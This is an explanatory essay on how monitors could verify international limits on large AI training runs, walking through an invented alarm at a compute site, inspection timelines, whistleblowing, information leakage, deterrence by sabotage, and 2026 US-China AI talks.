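In the last example, where most operators declared their training in advance, about one alarm in 43 was real. That is too few to justify shutting down a cluster, so the monitor has to investigate further. It makes sense to begin with checks that cost little and reveal few secrets, but the training run continues in the meantime. If the monitor waits for each step to finish before starting the next, the steps can use up most of the available time. Under a low compute threshold, the run will end before the second step is complete.

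### Six steps and a deadline

In a hypothetical case, an operator has declared that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents runs only inference. Any training run of 10^25 FLOP or more needs approval. A power meter outside the site detects signs of training and triggers an alarm after a day. If every chip is training at 40% utilisation, the run will take 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

The eight days for an inspection come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The other times are assumptions.

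| Step | What it can settle | What it exposes | Days allowed | Share of 10^25 FLOP reached by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck the instrument | Whether the meter works and the signal lasts | Nothing new | 1 | 7% |
| Ask the operator | Whether there is an explanation that the monitor can check | The monitor's suspicion, and roughly what it can see | 2 | 14% |
| Compare records | Whether logs, bills and network traffic fit the explanation | Customers, schedules, how efficiently the site runs | 5 | 31% |
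| Interview staff | Who ordered the work and why | Internal plans, and the names of people who talk | 5 | 48% |
| Inspect the site | What the chips are running now | Hardware, layout, perhaps code and weights | 8 | 76% |
| Demand a pause | Little, but it stops the run | The accusation itself, to customers and the press | 2 | 83% |

The monitor starts by checking the meter's seal and clock and comparing its readings with those of a second meter. Here the second meter shows the same rhythm, so the first one isn't broken. The cause could still be harmless, such as a power controller switching up and down.

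When the monitor asks, the operator answers that it is running a large batch of test questions through a model it will soon release. This is plausible, since such a batch can produce a similar rhythm of activity. But asking also alerts a dishonest operator, who might stop the job or alter the logs. The monitor should demand hashes of the existing logs in the same message so that it can detect any later changes.

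The test plan and job log support the story for 8,000 chips. The log lists the other 2,000 as "under maintenance", but the site's total power use suggests that they are busy. Those 2,000 chips could explain the alarm, because Kimpson and colleagues' tracker detected every simulated run even when the large job used only 20% of the power.

This finding doesn't rule out a risky run, but it could give the monitor much more time. A run on 2,000 chips would need about 145 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, instead of the 29 days needed with all 10,000. The monitor shouldn't rely on the later deadline until it has confirmed what the other 8,000 chips are doing, for instance by re-running a sample of the test answers.

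The monitor could also ask the operator to pause the 2,000 chips for ten minutes. If the rhythm disappears from the meter readings, those chips are probably the source. The pause would use up only about 333 chip-hours, so an honest operator would have little reason to refuse.

### People who know what the job is

Investigators can separately interview the engineers and technicians involved in the work scheduled on those 2,000 chips and look for contradictions between their accounts and the logs. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie-detection technology might one day help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

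A whistleblower can start an investigation before any instrument raises an alarm, and can report things that no meter records, such as a plan to train next month. Baker and colleagues have in mind narrow, non-public programmes in which staff report suspected violations to the verifying body without publishing company secrets. These programmes also have to protect staff from their own government, which may be the party breaking the agreement.

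Researchers disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes them as likely to be effective for a wide range of claims, including claims about chip production. Baker and colleagues are less confident, partly because some accomplices may be able to lie undetected. The more cautious view seems right for a state project, whose managers can choose loyal staff and punish the families of those who talk. A commercial developer has much less control over its employees, who change jobs often and may be legally protected if they report.

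In the invented case, a technician says the 2,000 chips belong to another team, which is fine-tuning the model the site serves to customers. The monitor now knows what to look for, but it can't treat the statement as proof. It also has to keep the technician's name out of any question to the operator.

### Challenge inspections and pauses

A *challenge inspection* is a visit at short notice to a site under suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand one. The host can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site, and they can then stay for 84 hours, so the whole process can last up to eight days. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

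Inspectors can do a lot without special chips. *Mechanisms* argues that more access can often replace missing technology, so an agreement needn't wait for the technology to mature. Inspectors can count the site's chips and trace the network cables between them. If the operator also grants temporary access to its code, they can collect correctly labelled readings from that site, which makes the site's other work easier to classify.

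At the invented site, the inspectors confirm the technician's account. By day 22 the 2,000 chips have done about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 15% of the threshold. The operator made a false declaration but was not carrying out a risky run.

That verdict depends on how the rule counts compute. Suppose it adds fine-tuning to the compute from earlier training, as the EU's rule does, and the earlier training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The fine-tuning would then have taken the total past 10^25 FLOP on day 15, a week before the inspectors finished. So one of the monitor's first questions to the operator should be how much compute went into training the model before the fine-tuning.

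An operator might refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can make refusal a violation in itself, and that the parties can presume it hides something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Without such a rule, refusing would be the easiest way to defeat an investigation. But the rule also makes an operator look guilty when it refuses only to protect its secrets, so the rule is fair only if the inspection protects those secrets.

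Pausing all 10,000 chips for a week would lose 1.68 million chip-hours and cut off the site's customers. Pausing only the 2,000 suspect chips would lose a fifth as many chip-hours and leave the declared service running. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no one party can use the monitoring system to harm a competitor. Getting approval takes time, so it would help if the parties agreed beforehand on who can order a short provisional pause.

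### When the steps take too long

The six steps end on day 24, five days before the deadline. That margin depends on the operator training with 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the site reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 15 days, one day after the interviews end and before the inspectors are let in.

The monitor can save time by taking several steps at once. If it questions the operator, demands the records and requests an inspection as soon as it has rechecked the meter, the inspection could end on day 10 and a pause could begin on day 12, early enough even for the 15-day run. But then every alarm that the recheck doesn't rule out leads to an inspection, including the 42 out of 43 that are false, and each inspection exposes secrets.

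Even this would be too slow if the threshold were much lower. The same site could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about three days, so the monitor would have to demand a pause before investigating.

War on the Rocks warns that detecting a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". The article therefore calls for evidence from the hardware during training, a rapid challenge process and graduated penalties, which might start with closer inspection and escalate to suspending access to the other side's market. A monitor whose only penalty is severe may hesitate to use it until the evidence is overwhelming, and by then the run may be over.

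### Why states refuse access that would clear them

A state that is obeying the rules can still have good reasons to turn away inspectors. Its rival needs to see enough of its activity to be confident that it is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work War on the Rocks summarises, use this conflict to explain why arms control is so rare. The conflict is worst when the rival can't see enough from outside and the forbidden activity would take place in the same buildings as permitted work.

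AI clusters fit this description closely. To check one training run, a monitor might ask about the number of chips, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also show how quickly the country can assemble computing power for an emergency, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites work for the military. A rival who saw even the job log in the invented case would learn that the company is about to release a new model.

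According to War on the Rocks, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify two properties of a technology that affect whether states can agree to limit it: how easily an outsider can tell forbidden uses from permitted ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian industry.

Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use, so a satellite can count them without revealing much else. But a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and it may stand in a factory full of unrelated trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent system of international verification. Political disputes, including those over export controls and the secrecy of defensive research, contributed to that failure, but the technology itself made them harder to settle.

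A large AI cluster is easy to see but has many possible uses. Monitoring that depends on the cluster's size, such as finding the building and counting its chips, should therefore be easier to negotiate than monitoring what the chips are doing. But only monitoring what the chips are doing can distinguish training from inference.

An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defence think tank, argues that the comparison with arms control is a category error. It says AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapons that states can count and cap, and that the real contest is over chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a strong objection to any treaty that claims to limit what AI can do. It is a weaker objection to an agreement to give notice of large training runs, because a state can count runs even if it can't count capability. War on the Rocks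 itself describes compute as a useful warning sign for now, and expects the parties to replace it as the technology changes.

### Sending out only the answer

In his War on the Rocks article, Mark Daley proposes a requirement he calls *filterability*. The monitoring system should separate the answer to the compliance question from any other information it could obtain, and the inspected party should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. In the invented case, the answer might be that no run above 10^25 FLOP had occurred since the last check. The job logs, staff statements and model weights would stay on site.

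Before anyone relied on such a system, a technical body would have to state what each channel could reveal beyond the answer itself. It would then test how much additional information leaked when someone asked repeatedly or combined the answers with other data.

Daley has serious doubts about how well this would work. He describes a method that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that it works for a whole regime facing a hostile state. Narrow answers also reveal more as they accumulate. A rival that learned every week whether a large run was under way would know to within a week when each run started and ended. Combined with satellite images, hiring records and chip deliveries, this could reveal a laboratory's whole development schedule. A rival can also store today's answers and analyse them later with better AI, so the inspected state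 has to guess what those future systems might infer.

Better monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. States that fear these inferences will hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether they are complying. Critics at home can use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, and those checks make the fear worse. Daley expects filterability to slow this cycle but not end it.

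Daley also wants to make it harder to win an argument by exaggerating technical doubts. In the nuclear test-ban debates, for example, opponents pointed out that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. The effect was real, but its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. Daley suggests testing AI monitoring methods against threats that the parties have agreed on beforehand, with independent replication and published margins of error. A vetted panel could handle the sensitive details and release only its conclusions.

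The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent for joint technical work before a political agreement. It spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty. But the alarm level for an AI cluster might be out of date within a year, so Daley wants short cycles of testing that begin before governments have fixed their negotiating positions.

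### Rivals who watch without permission

A rival state that has no agreement with the operator's government can't take most of the six steps. It has no right to question the operator, see the logs or inspect the site. It also can't order a pause, though it may be able to force one by sabotage.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on that last possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call the theory *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project, and that knowing this would deter any state from trying. The rivals might begin with espionage and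 covert sabotage of the training, then move on to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres.

This works only if the rivals can recognise such a project. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could mistake harmless work for a bid for dominance, or miss a real one.

From outside, the invented site looked like an inference centre that had secretly begun to train on 10,000 chips, when in fact a fifth of them were fine-tuning a customer-service model. An attack would have hit a commercial service over a false declaration, and its victims would have seen it as unprovoked. A rival could also miss a real project by watching only buildings and chips, which would have shown no sign of the speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic in 2026.

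The original proposal offers partial answers. It puts espionage first so that a state knows what it is dealing with before doing any damage, and spies inside a laboratory can learn things that satellite images don't show. It also recommends that the major powers distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses such as consumer services, and it raises the possibility that AI systems could carry out inspections without revealing secrets.

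These replies make an attack on an ordinary chatbot site less likely, but they don't remove the objection. A spy may report a rumour or arrive too late. Inspections need the other side's cooperation, which deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary. An AI inspector would have to meet the standard of filterability that Daley doubts anyone can yet achieve.

The two approaches also depend on opposite beliefs about how much a lead in AI is worth. Daley thinks states will exchange warnings only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a lead could be decisive, the state that was ahead would have little reason to give notice. Its rivals would also be most tempted to sabotage in that case, and would have the least reliable information.

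### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a "bilateral communication channel" for reporting incidents, according to the White House's summary of the September summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next meeting is due by November. The two countries have not agreed to announce training runs to each other, and it was not clear which incidents would count or what notice each side would give.

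The Chinese foreign ministry described the agreement in similar terms. Before the two leaders met again in November, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

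On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific description of the channel so far. According to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), he said it would let each country promptly tell the other about serious incidents involving its own models. He also expected the two governments to share good practice on testing models before release.

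As described, the channel would help after something had gone wrong. For instance, if American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could tell Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack. But the channel would not oblige either government to answer a question about a suspicious cluster, and a monitor would need that answer after an alarm.

The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November didn't publicly settle these points. Reuters' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to keep AI under human control. Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep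 humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. By the end of November, neither side had announced any requirement to give notice of training.

Even a well-designed channel would require information that, as Lee and Hedlin point out, American and Chinese developers don't currently give their governments. The voluntary accord that leading American companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to reporting them to a regulator or meeting a deadline.

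The two governments also lack the staff to interpret such reports. The main US centre for testing AI models has a budget of $15 million a year, about a sixth of its British counterpart's. China has no equivalent central body and divides oversight among several ministries and agencies. If a warning about the invented site reached Beijing or Washington today, officials would first have to work out which office should investigate it.
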